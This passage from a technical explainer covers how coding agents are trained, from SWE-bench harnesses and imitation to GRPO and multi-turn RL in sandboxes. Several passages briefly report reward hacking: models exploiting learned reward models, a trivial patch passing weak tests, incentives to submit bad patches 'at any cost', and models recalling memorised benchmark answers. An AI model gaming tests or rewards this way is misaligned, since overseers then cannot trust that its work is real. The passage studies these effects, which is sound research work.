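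Masking may throw away something useful, though. Unlike the weather service's reply, a terminal's output can often be predicted from the command, and a model that can predict a failing test has learned something about code. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 terminal sessions, with and without the mask, and then gave both versions the same RL. After fine-tuning, the smaller model solved about 4.5% of the tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0 either way. After RL, it solved 5.6% if its fine-tuning had used the mask and 7.2% if it hadn't, a gap of between one and two tasks because the benchmark has only 89. With the larger model, the masked version did better on a single attempt and the unmasked version did better when each had 16 attempts. A more telling result is that masked training left the models worse at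 predicting terminal output than they had been before any fine-tuning.

### Was a loop enough?

AutoGPT, which Richards released in 2023, put an existing model in a loop and let it choose its own next steps, with no new training. Zeng and colleagues listed it among several projects that had built "powerful agents" this way. They also pointed out that open models such as Llama did far worse as agents than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that a loop could only use abilities the model already had.

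Programming soon had a benchmark that could measure how much a loop contributed. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch that passes the tests. On average, a project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changed 33 lines.

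The codebases would not fit into a model's context, so Jimenez and colleagues used a standard search method to pick files and asked the model for a patch in a single response. Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the issues. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. But Claude 2 also could not run tests or open other files, and it resolved only 4.8% of the issues even when given exactly the files that the human fix had changed.

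In May 2024 an overlapping group, including Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who had also worked on ReAct, gave models both. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harness in which the model wrote a thought and a command at each step, as in ReAct, and received the output. The group did no training. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved on the full benchmark and on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bugs.

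| Set-up | Model | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search, one answer | Claude 2 | 1.96% | 3.00% |
| File search, one answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| Loop with a plain Linux shell | GPT-4 Turbo | not run | 11.00% |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 13.00% |

With GPT-4 Turbo's parameters unchanged, the loop with a plain shell raised the score on the Lite subset by about eight percentage points, and better commands raised it by seven more. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, its searches return at most 50 results, and its edit command rejects changes with certain errors, such as invalid syntax. Removing the edit command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%. Some tools that suit people worked poorly for the model. When Yang and colleagues added a search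 that stepped through matches one by one, as a code editor does, the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context, and it did worse than with no search command at all.

A loop was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo a passable agent, though each task cost roughly ten times as much. Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder but found their performance as agents subpar, and many models had context windows too small for a long session.

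Better training could make as much difference as a better harness. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran two commercial models in the same harness, OpenHands, on the same 230 tasks, with up to 50 turns per task. GPT-4o solved 19 tasks, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, solved 67. Since the harness was the same, the gap must come from the models. But we can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic had used RL, had fine-tuned on agent sessions or had simply trained a model that was better at programming.

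### What became of SWE-bench Verified

Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue description left out something the tests required. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 that experts had reviewed, with three experts per task. Developers of leading models soon reported scores on it routinely. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark that month.

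OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that flawed tasks caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix under any other name fails. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models scored just below that.

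The second reason was that models had encountered the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of this.

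These problems make it risky to compare the scores of different models, particularly recent ones. They matter less for the 2024 comparison between harnesses, because anything GPT-4 Turbo had memorized of the answers was available to it both with and without the loop.

### A workflow that competed with agents

Two months after SWE-agent, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether anyone needed agents for this work. Their system, also called Agentless, follows a fixed sequence:

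1. The model receives a list of the project's files and picks the suspicious ones, and a separate search adds more. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
2. It writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. A program runs the best of these along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the top one.

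In Agentless, the model never decides what happens next. The system resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, and cost 70 cents per issue. Xia and colleagues argued that the models of 2024 were not ready for more freedom, because an agent might take 30 or 40 turns, got confused easily by irrelevant output, and tended to build on its early mistakes.

OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding performance of GPT-4o and o1. A higher score with Agentless meant that a model was better at finding and fixing bugs on request, but it was not evidence that the model had become a better agent.

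A fixed sequence can't return to an earlier stage. *PatchPilot* (2025) noted that when the candidate patches fail validation, Agentless can't revise its diagnosis. With the shopping-cart bug, no candidate patch could remove the workaround in `invoice.py` unless the first stage had happened to pick that file.

For weaker models, giving up autonomy for a fixed workflow was often worthwhile. Pan and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on SWE-bench Lite before training it themselves. It resolved 3% of the issues in OpenHands, where it had to plan for itself, and 19% in MoatlessTools, which restricts the model to predefined steps. Workflows also remained useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) still used a simplified version of Agentless and applied RL to patch writing, and Kimi-Dev's developers used workflow training to prepare the model for agent work.

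### Imitating whole sessions

The other remedy for weak agents was to train them on the sessions of strong ones. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4, and in some cases GPT-3.5, carry out tasks in six settings, including a Linux terminal, a database and an online shop. They kept 1,866 sessions, nearly all of them fully successful, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mix of these and ordinary conversations. The largest version then performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on kinds of agent tasks that were not in the training data. Much of the improvement came from making fewer elementary mistakes, such as badly formatted commands, repeated output and refusals to answer. They concluded that Llama 2 already had the underlying ability and that training had made it usable.

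SWE-bench's training data consisted of 19,000 issues with their fixes, but it had no working installations of the projects, so nobody could run the code. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 software engineering tasks from 11 other Python projects. Each task came with the project's software installed and its tests ready to run. Setting this up took about 200 hours of human work.

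Pan and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks in OpenHands. The tests passed in 491 sessions, which averaged 19 turns. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on those sessions. The 32-billion-parameter version's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The smaller model also got stuck repeating one action in 21% of its sessions, down from 40% before training.

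The 491 sessions contain about 9 million tokens, while the first Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens of code. Qwen is unlikely to have learned much about programming from so little text. It more likely learned how to conduct a session, for example when to look at a file, when to run the tests and what to do after an error.

This was training for agency in the ordinary sense, and it involved no RL. Like Golubev and colleagues' warm-up before RL, it used only the successful attempts and left out the 5,557 failures. RL may still have contributed indirectly. If OpenAI or Anthropic used RL to make their models better agents, Qwen would have learned some of the resulting habits from the recordings.

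Imitation also depended on having a better agent to imitate. Pan and colleagues ran their trained 32-billion-parameter model on the SWE-Gym tasks six times and collected 868 successful sessions. They added these to the original 491 and trained the base model again on the mixture. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, down from 15.3% with the original sessions alone. In MoatlessTools, where the tasks are shorter, models did improve by imitating their own successes, but the larger one gained less than a percentage point. Pan and colleagues suggested that a stronger base model or an RL algorithm such as PPO might work better.

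## What changed when rewards came from running code?

Between late 2024 and early 2025, developers found that they could run RL for much longer when a program computed the reward than when a model of human preferences did. Their models became far better at contest mathematics and programming. This did not yet make them agents, because in most of this training the episode still ended after the model gave one answer. The few experiments that let a model respond to test results used short puzzles.

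### Tests in place of raters

InstructGPT depended on labellers and on a reward model that only approximated their preferences. For code, a test suite can replace both. Once someone has written the tests, scoring another attempt takes almost no effort, and every attempt must meet the same standard.

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective used for human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. It applied the method to mathematics and to tasks where a program can check whether instructions were followed. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), names two advantages: the reward is no longer subjective, and nobody has to collect preference data.

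When rewards came from running code, models could train on a very large number of attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and scored 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. Chen and colleagues had tested about as many programs in 2021, but not to compute rewards.

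Writing good tests still takes work. Contest sites don't publish their hidden tests, so for several thousand problems DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. It then threw out tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect solutions. A weak test suite can reward code that doesn't solve the problem, as with the patch that just returned 10.

### Eight attempts at one bug

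PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, normally gets its baseline from a second model of about the same size, which is trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This second model takes a lot of compute, and DeepSeek found the reward especially hard to predict during long reasoning, because the model answering may later retract what it has written. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task.

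GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The training software computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards, and gives each answer an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.
4. It changes the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

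Suppose the model writes eight patches for the shopping-cart bug and two pass. The mean reward μ is 2/8, or 0.25. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| | Each of the 2 passing patches | Each of the 6 failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero. Every token in a passing patch gets an advantage of 1.73, even if it had nothing to do with the patch's success, and every token in a failing patch gets −0.58.

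The update maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for that drift, as in InstructGPT. At the start of an update every ρᵢ is 1, and the step is the REINFORCE step with the advantage in place of r − b. If ε is 0.2, the term for a passing patch with an advantage of 1.73 stops growing once the patch is 1.2 times as likely as before, when the term reaches 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08. This limits how much one batch can change the model. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, in the first RL stage of its R1 model because a low value could cancel the updates for many tokens.

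As with REINFORCE, the model learns nothing if all eight patches fail or all eight pass, because every reward then equals the mean. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a group of eight, that is 10% when p is 0.25 and 66% when p is 0.05. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that in 44% of groups of eight, all attempts would pass or all would fail. The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and draws extra ones until the batch is full. On hard tasks, that can mean discarding most groups. For example, if a model had a 2% chance on every issue, which was Claude 2's average on SWE-bench, 85% of groups of eight would contain no success.

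The division by σ is more contentious. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because it gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than those in between. Bay and Yearick still describe GRPO as the "workhorse" of this kind of training. Its main attraction seems to be that it takes fewer resources. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its default settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

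### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

*Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long text that works through the problem, and OpenAI used RL to improve that reasoning. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. On the contest site Codeforces, o1's rating was 1,673, above 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o's was 808, above 11%. o1's accuracy rose with more RL and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not explain which algorithm it used or how it computed the rewards.

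OpenAI said more about tools in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, but by early 2025 it had trained o1, a model best known for reasoning, to write code, run it in a secure environment and improve it before answering. The paper does not make clear whether o1 learned this through RL or by imitation.

OpenAI also reported results for two more models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The first, o1-ioi, was o1 with extra RL on programming. In the contest, it wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and software that engineers had built for the purpose grouped the programs by their outputs, ranked them and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600. An early version of o3, a later model, was tested on the same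 problems after the contest and scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI simply submitted the 50 answers with the longest reasoning out of 1,024.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 often checked its program by writing a slower, simpler one and comparing their results on small inputs. Nobody had designed this check for o3, and the researchers attributed it to RL. The gap between the IOI scores of 213 and 395.64 can't be credited to RL alone, because o3 also had much more training compute than o1, and the version that took the IOI problems had newer training data.

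In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that others could copy. The company trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and code that passed tests, and gave an additional reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps, sometimes with the word "wait".

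R1-Zero had examples to imitate even without fine-tuning. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's training text contained many worked solutions, including a significant number of answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. RL could strengthen reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally.

R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, with alternating stages of imitation and RL. The source of the reward mattered because, in DeepSeek's tests, models came to exploit learned reward models during long training. DeepSeek therefore avoided them for reasoning tasks and used them for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage. R1-Zero, by contrast, had trained on programmed rewards for 10,400 steps.

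R1's training gave it no experience of taking actions and responding to the results. DeepSeek said that the model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. When R1-Zero wrote "wait" and tried another method, it was responding to its own text. The RL data included about 8,000 bugs from real GitHub issues, each with the faulty code and unit tests to score the repair, but the model submitted a single answer per attempt and learned only from the score.

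DeepSeek did not use RL extensively for software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reported no huge improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, in that area. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, and an intermediate version of R1 scored 25.6%. The next version, fine-tuned on a large set of examples that included software engineering, scored 44.8%, and the final RL stage brought the score to 53.3%, so learning from examples still contributed a great deal to practical coding.

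### Real bugs without a loop

Later agent training combined two features that research projects at Meta had used separately, real bugs and repeated attempts. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on real bugs but had it answer only once. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let a model try again after seeing test results, but on contest puzzles. Jade Copet, Quentin Carbonneaux and Gabriel Synnaeve worked on both.

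| | SWE-RL | RLEF |
|---|---|---|
| Task | fix a bug reported on GitHub | write a program for a contest puzzle |
| Input | the issue and the full text of relevant files | the puzzle, then test results after each failed attempt |
| Answers per episode | 1 | up to 3 |
| Code run during training | none | every program the model submits |
| Main reward | similarity to the human fix, from 0 to 1 | 1 if the last program passes all tests, −1 if not |
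| Penalty for a malformed answer | −1 | −0.2 |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |

Wei and colleagues collected about 11 million GitHub pull requests, excluding projects used in SWE-bench, and selected ones in which a programmer had fixed a reported bug. The prompt contained the bug report, every file the programmer had changed, and some relevant files that needed no changes. They added the unchanged files because a model trained without them learned to edit everything it was given. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote its edits, and a standard Python function compared its patch with the programmer's.

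A program computes this reward without checking whether the patch works. Suppose the human fix for the shopping cart is `for i in range(len(prices)):`. Patch B, which wrongly drops the last price, has the line `for i in range(0, len(prices) - 1):`. Patch C, which works, has `for p in prices:`. If the Python function compares only these lines, B scores 0.89 and C scores 0.68, so the broken patch gets the higher reward. Wei and colleagues recognised that their reward could discourage correct solutions that differ from the programmer's.

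They accepted this for practical reasons. Comparing two texts is quick and, unlike running tests, doesn't require a working installation of the project. The partial credit was useful too. When they trained another version with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Most groups must have received only zeros, which left GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

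The trained model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. This was the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and its developers considered it comparable to GPT-4o. But the evaluation did run code. In a simplified version of the Agentless workflow, the model wrote 500 patches for each issue, along with tests to reproduce the bug. The workflow then ran these tests and submitted the highest-ranked patch. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. The doubts about memorised SWE-bench answers apply here too, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) was still examining them.

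In a simpler comparison that better shows what RL added, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and let it write one patch.

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | Correctly formatted | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the original model's answers failed because their edits were in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on examples fixed that about as well as RL did, so RL's advantage over imitation was about five percentage points. RL also improved performance outside the training task. On the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% when the marking was more tolerant of formatting. The gains were larger on CRUXEval, where a model works out what a short program does without running it. Accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 61.9%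 to 75.5%.

SWE-RL involved no actions beyond writing one patch. The model never opened a file, and no test result came back to it.

### A loop without real bugs

In 2022, Le and colleagues rewarded code for passing tests. Gehring and colleagues later also gave the model the test results as text and let it respond before the episode ended. They used programming contest problems from a collection called CodeContests. Each problem has a few public tests, often just one, and many private tests. If a program fails a public test, the harness shows the model the input, the expected output and what the program printed, or reports an error or a timeout. The episode ends when the public tests pass or after three attempts, and the final program must pass the private tests too. Because these stay hidden, the model can't earn the reward by copying the expected outputs into its program.

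In one example, the puzzle gives two numbers, l and r, and asks for the largest remainder possible when one whole number in that range is divided by another that is no bigger. For 8 and 26, the model's first program printed 13, and the harness reported that the answer should be 12. The second program tried every divisor, which was correct but timed out on large numbers. After receiving the timeout message, the model wrote a third program that calculated the best divisor directly and passed every test.

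This was multi-turn RL, but in most respects the model was not yet an agent. It could only submit whole programs, and the harness determined when the attempts ended. Under the working definition, this setup is closer to a workflow.

Training raised the share of test puzzles that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved from 27.5% to 40.1%, with at most three attempts at each. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 10.5% to 16.0%. The best earlier system, which used GPT-4 in a fixed workflow, had solved 29% when it could write 100 programs and submit five. Training the larger model took 2,304 GPUs about 20 hours, though running the tests may have required little compute.

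Gehring and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to use the feedback or had just become better at solving puzzles. Before training, the larger Llama did only slightly better with feedback than with three independent attempts, and the Llama models often submitted the same program again. GPT-4o did slightly worse with feedback. After training, the larger Llama solved 30.3% of the puzzles with independent attempts and 40.1% with feedback. When the researchers substituted test results from an unrelated puzzle, the model repaired far fewer programs, so the content of the feedback mattered.

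They also trained models in other ways and gave them all three attempts with feedback at the end:

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Imitation of successful sessions | 10.0% | 27.2% |
| RL on single answers | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| RL over several turns | 16.0% | 40.1% |

RL on single answers gave a little under half of the larger model's improvement, while nearly all of the smaller model's improvement depended on training over several turns. Imitating more than 300,000 successful sessions did not help either model, although imitation had accounted for most of the improvement in SWE-RL's comparison. One likely reason is that the untrained Llama could already write a program in the required format, so it had less to gain from examples.

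*RLEF* concludes, in its plain-language summary for the ICML conference, that developers should use RL to train models in the settings where people will use them. Its own setting was narrow, since every task was one short program with tests already written, and the model never had to find its way around a project or divide a large job into parts.

Agent training could be dated from the first RL on real software repairs, which points to SWE-RL or DeepSeek's 8,000 bugs. If the model must also respond to results during training, the starting point could be RLEF, from October 2024, or the earlier WebGPT. SWE-RL describes a plan to combine the two approaches by letting the model run code in the repository and learn from what happened. This required working copies of thousands of real projects, each in its own sandbox, and enough computing power to run long episodes in them.

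## How is a model trained inside a sandbox?

Developers have the model attempt the same task several times in a sandbox, run tests on each result, and then make what the model wrote in the better attempts more likely. Two open projects did this with real software bugs in 2025, and each nearly doubled the share of bugs its model fixed. OpenAI says it used RL to train o3, deep research and codex-1 on tasks that involved tools, but it has published far less about its methods than those projects have. The training is difficult mostly because episodes are long, and a model may issue a hundred commands before it gets a single reward.

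### One bug, from image to reward

Golubev and colleagues print one of their training tasks in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry that stores large datasets in pieces called shards. A user reported that the function `get_shape` still returned a dataset's old size after `set_shard` replaced a shard with a smaller one. The user's script removes one row from a ten-row dataset and gets 10 instead of 9.

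The task file identifies the version of the code before the fix. It also contains the programmer's own fix, which is one added line, and a new test. For such a task, developers first build an image, which is a saved file system with the operating system, Python, the packages the project needs and the old code. A program then starts a fresh container from this image for each attempt, so nothing the model deletes or installs in one attempt can affect the next.

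The episode might then go as follows. The session is invented, but the harness that Golubev and colleagues used accepts these commands.

| Turn | The model writes (mask 1) | The environment returns (mask 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | instructions, a list of commands and the bug report |
| 1 | a plan to reproduce the bug, and a command that runs the user's script | `((10, 3), (10,), (10,), (10,))` |
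| 2 | `search_file "def set_shard" deepchem/data/datasets.py` | the line where the function starts |
| 3 | `open deepchem/data/datasets.py 2270` | the text of the function |
| 4 | an `edit` command that adds one line, so that `get_shape` stops using the old size | the edited part of the file |
| 5 | the command from turn 1 again | `((9, 3), (9,), (9,), (9,))` |
| 6 | `submit` | nothing, because the episode is over |

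A program adds the new test to the project only now, then runs it. The test passes, so the reward R is 1. The task file lists no other tests that must keep passing, so a patch that broke another part of DeepChem could have earned the same reward.

Golubev and colleagues also penalise long sessions. For an attempt with n turns, where n is at least 10, they add

−(n − 10)/(T − 10)

to the reward. T is the maximum number of turns, which was 40 in the first stage of their training. A fix in six turns earns 1, a fix in 25 turns earns 0.5, and a fix that takes all 40 earns 0, the same as a failure in under ten turns. If every attempt at a task fails, the formula favours the quicker failures. A model that gives up gains nothing over one that submits a bad patch, and Golubev and colleagues noticed that this encourages it to submit something "at any cost".

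### Training on the model's own tokens

The model makes ten attempts at each task, and the training software compares their rewards using DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups with no differences. The update has GRPO's form, now with a mask and a separate ratio for each token. It maximises

(1/N) Σ mₖ min(ρₖA, clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)A),

where the sum runs over every token k in all the attempts, A is the advantage of the attempt that contains the token, and ρₖ is GRPO's ratio of new to old probability for that token. The mask mₖ is 1 for the tokens in the middle column of the table and 0 for those in the right-hand column, and N is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. Every such token counts equally, so long attempts have more influence than short ones.

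The mask keeps the model from learning to invent the environment's replies, as it does in fine-tuning on recorded tool use. In this example, the reply that would show a successful fix is `((9, 3), (9,), (9,), (9,))`. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) treats masking the environment's output as the standard step for extending GRPO from one turn to many.

Developers can also mask some of the model's own output. When Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its successful sessions before RL, they masked every turn that had caused a formatting error so the model wouldn't learn to repeat its malformed commands.

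### Two open experiments

Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. The tasks they removed included those whose tests would force the model to guess a name, the flaw OpenAI later described in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempted each remaining task ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the roughly 9% of attempts that succeeded.

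RL followed in two stages. In each round of the first stage, the model attempted 300 tasks ten times each. For the second stage, Golubev and colleagues doubled the limits to 80 turns and 131,000 tokens. They also removed tasks that had become easy or that the model had never solved, which left 2,028 tasks. The whole process took more than 100 rounds on a cluster of 128 GPUs. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed in a single attempt, including on two sets of newer tasks that were not in the training data.

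| Version | SWE-bench Verified | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The largest improvement came in the first RL stage. The second stage improved results on SWE-bench Verified, but the changes on the newer tasks were within the margin of error. Golubev and colleagues also let the final model work with twice as much text during testing as the earlier trained versions, which may explain some of the last 3.3 points.

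Together AI and a group called Agentica trained the DeepSWE model (unrelated to the 2026 benchmark of the same name) by RL alone, with no fine-tuning stage. They used about 4,500 tasks, none from the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Training took six days on 64 GPUs and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%. Each step used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran at once. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 100,000 attempts.

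Together AI describes this as training "from scratch", but it started with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and which could fix nearly a quarter of the bugs. Golubev and colleagues' model needed fine-tuning largely because it kept formatting commands incorrectly. Imitation could even hinder RL. When the DeepSWE developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on sessions by Claude models, 100 rounds of RL brought no further improvement. RL also achieved little with two other collections of tasks, where often every attempt in a group failed.

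By the end of training, the DeepSWE model often wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when locating a bug, but only 100 to 200 before a simple step such as searching a file. It also tended to look for the project's existing tests and run them before submitting. Neither habit was explicitly rewarded, though the evidence for them is a handful of sample sessions.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had announced products trained in a similar way some months earlier. Deep research, released in February 2025, is a version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, it was trained through "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks" and learned to plan and carry out a series of steps. OpenAI also says there that it had used the same RL methods for o1.

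According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned through RL to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python in a sandbox. Some training tasks had a known answer, and others came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good report. A second reasoning model graded the results against the answer or the rubric. The training resembled WebGPT's in 2021, in which a model also provided the reward, but WebGPT's reward model had no such answer or rubric to check against.

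When OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April, it said RL had taught the model to use tools and "to reason about when to use them". OpenAI had increased the compute for RL by an order of magnitude. The model's system card mentions only "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought".

In May, OpenAI released codex-1, a version of o3 for software engineering. According to *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025), the company trained it by RL on "real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments". The training was meant to teach the model to write code in a style that people like, follow instructions precisely, and rerun tests until they pass. Tests can't measure style, so OpenAI probably used another reward as well, but it doesn't say what. A safety note published the same day (OpenAI, 2025) repeats the description of the training almost word for word.

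| Model | Training tasks | Source of the reward | Score before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues' model | 7,249 bugs | tests, with a penalty for length | 20.5% and 39.0% |
| DeepSWE model | about 4,500 bugs | tests | 23% and 42.2% |
| Deep research | browsing tasks, number not given | a model with answers or rubrics | not given |
| o3 | not given | not given | not given |
| codex-1 | coding tasks, number not given | not given | not given |

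OpenAI's statements show that it had used multi-turn RL in a product by February 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed, because OpenAI published no scores for the same models without it. A leader of the deep research team said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that RL would "probably" be critical to building the most powerful agents.

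### One reward for a hundred turns

Every turn in the DeepChem episode was useful. In a longer episode, the model might open ten irrelevant files, break a function, repair it and eventually pass the test, and the update would reinforce all of these actions equally. After a failed attempt, the update would also discourage any useful actions, such as finding the right file in the second turn. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, useless actions should appear as often in failures as in successes, so their effects on the model should cancel out, but attempts in a sandbox are slow and expensive. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 47 proposed remedies, puts agent episodes at 100 turns or more and between 100,000 and a million tokens.

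Rewarding each turn can make an agent worse if the rewards are poorly chosen. Verma reports that simple per-turn rewards lowered one tool-using agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points because the rewards did not track which actions were useful.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, take their per-turn rewards from the tests. While the model works in one sandbox, a second sandbox copies each change to the code and runs the tests on it. A program then computes a progress score,

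Φ = 0.05f + 0.2(p − 0.1[b > 0] − 0.5b).

Here f measures how many of the relevant files the model has found and read, p is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. The term in square brackets is 1 if any test has broken and 0 otherwise. The reward for a turn is the change in Φ.

The shopping-cart bug has one failing test, for `total`, and 20 passing tests, one of which covers `invoice.py`. When the model corrects the loop, p goes from 0 to 1, but the invoice test breaks, so b is 1/20, or 0.05. The bracketed score is 1 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.875, and the turn earns 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. Removing the workaround from `invoice.py` fixes the broken test and earns the remaining 0.025. Earlier turns get a small share of later gains, so the action just before the loop edit receives about 0.03 for it. The model can't gain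 reward by breaking code and then fixing it, because it loses as much as it later regains. Training adds these amounts to the advantage from the final result, which still has the most weight.

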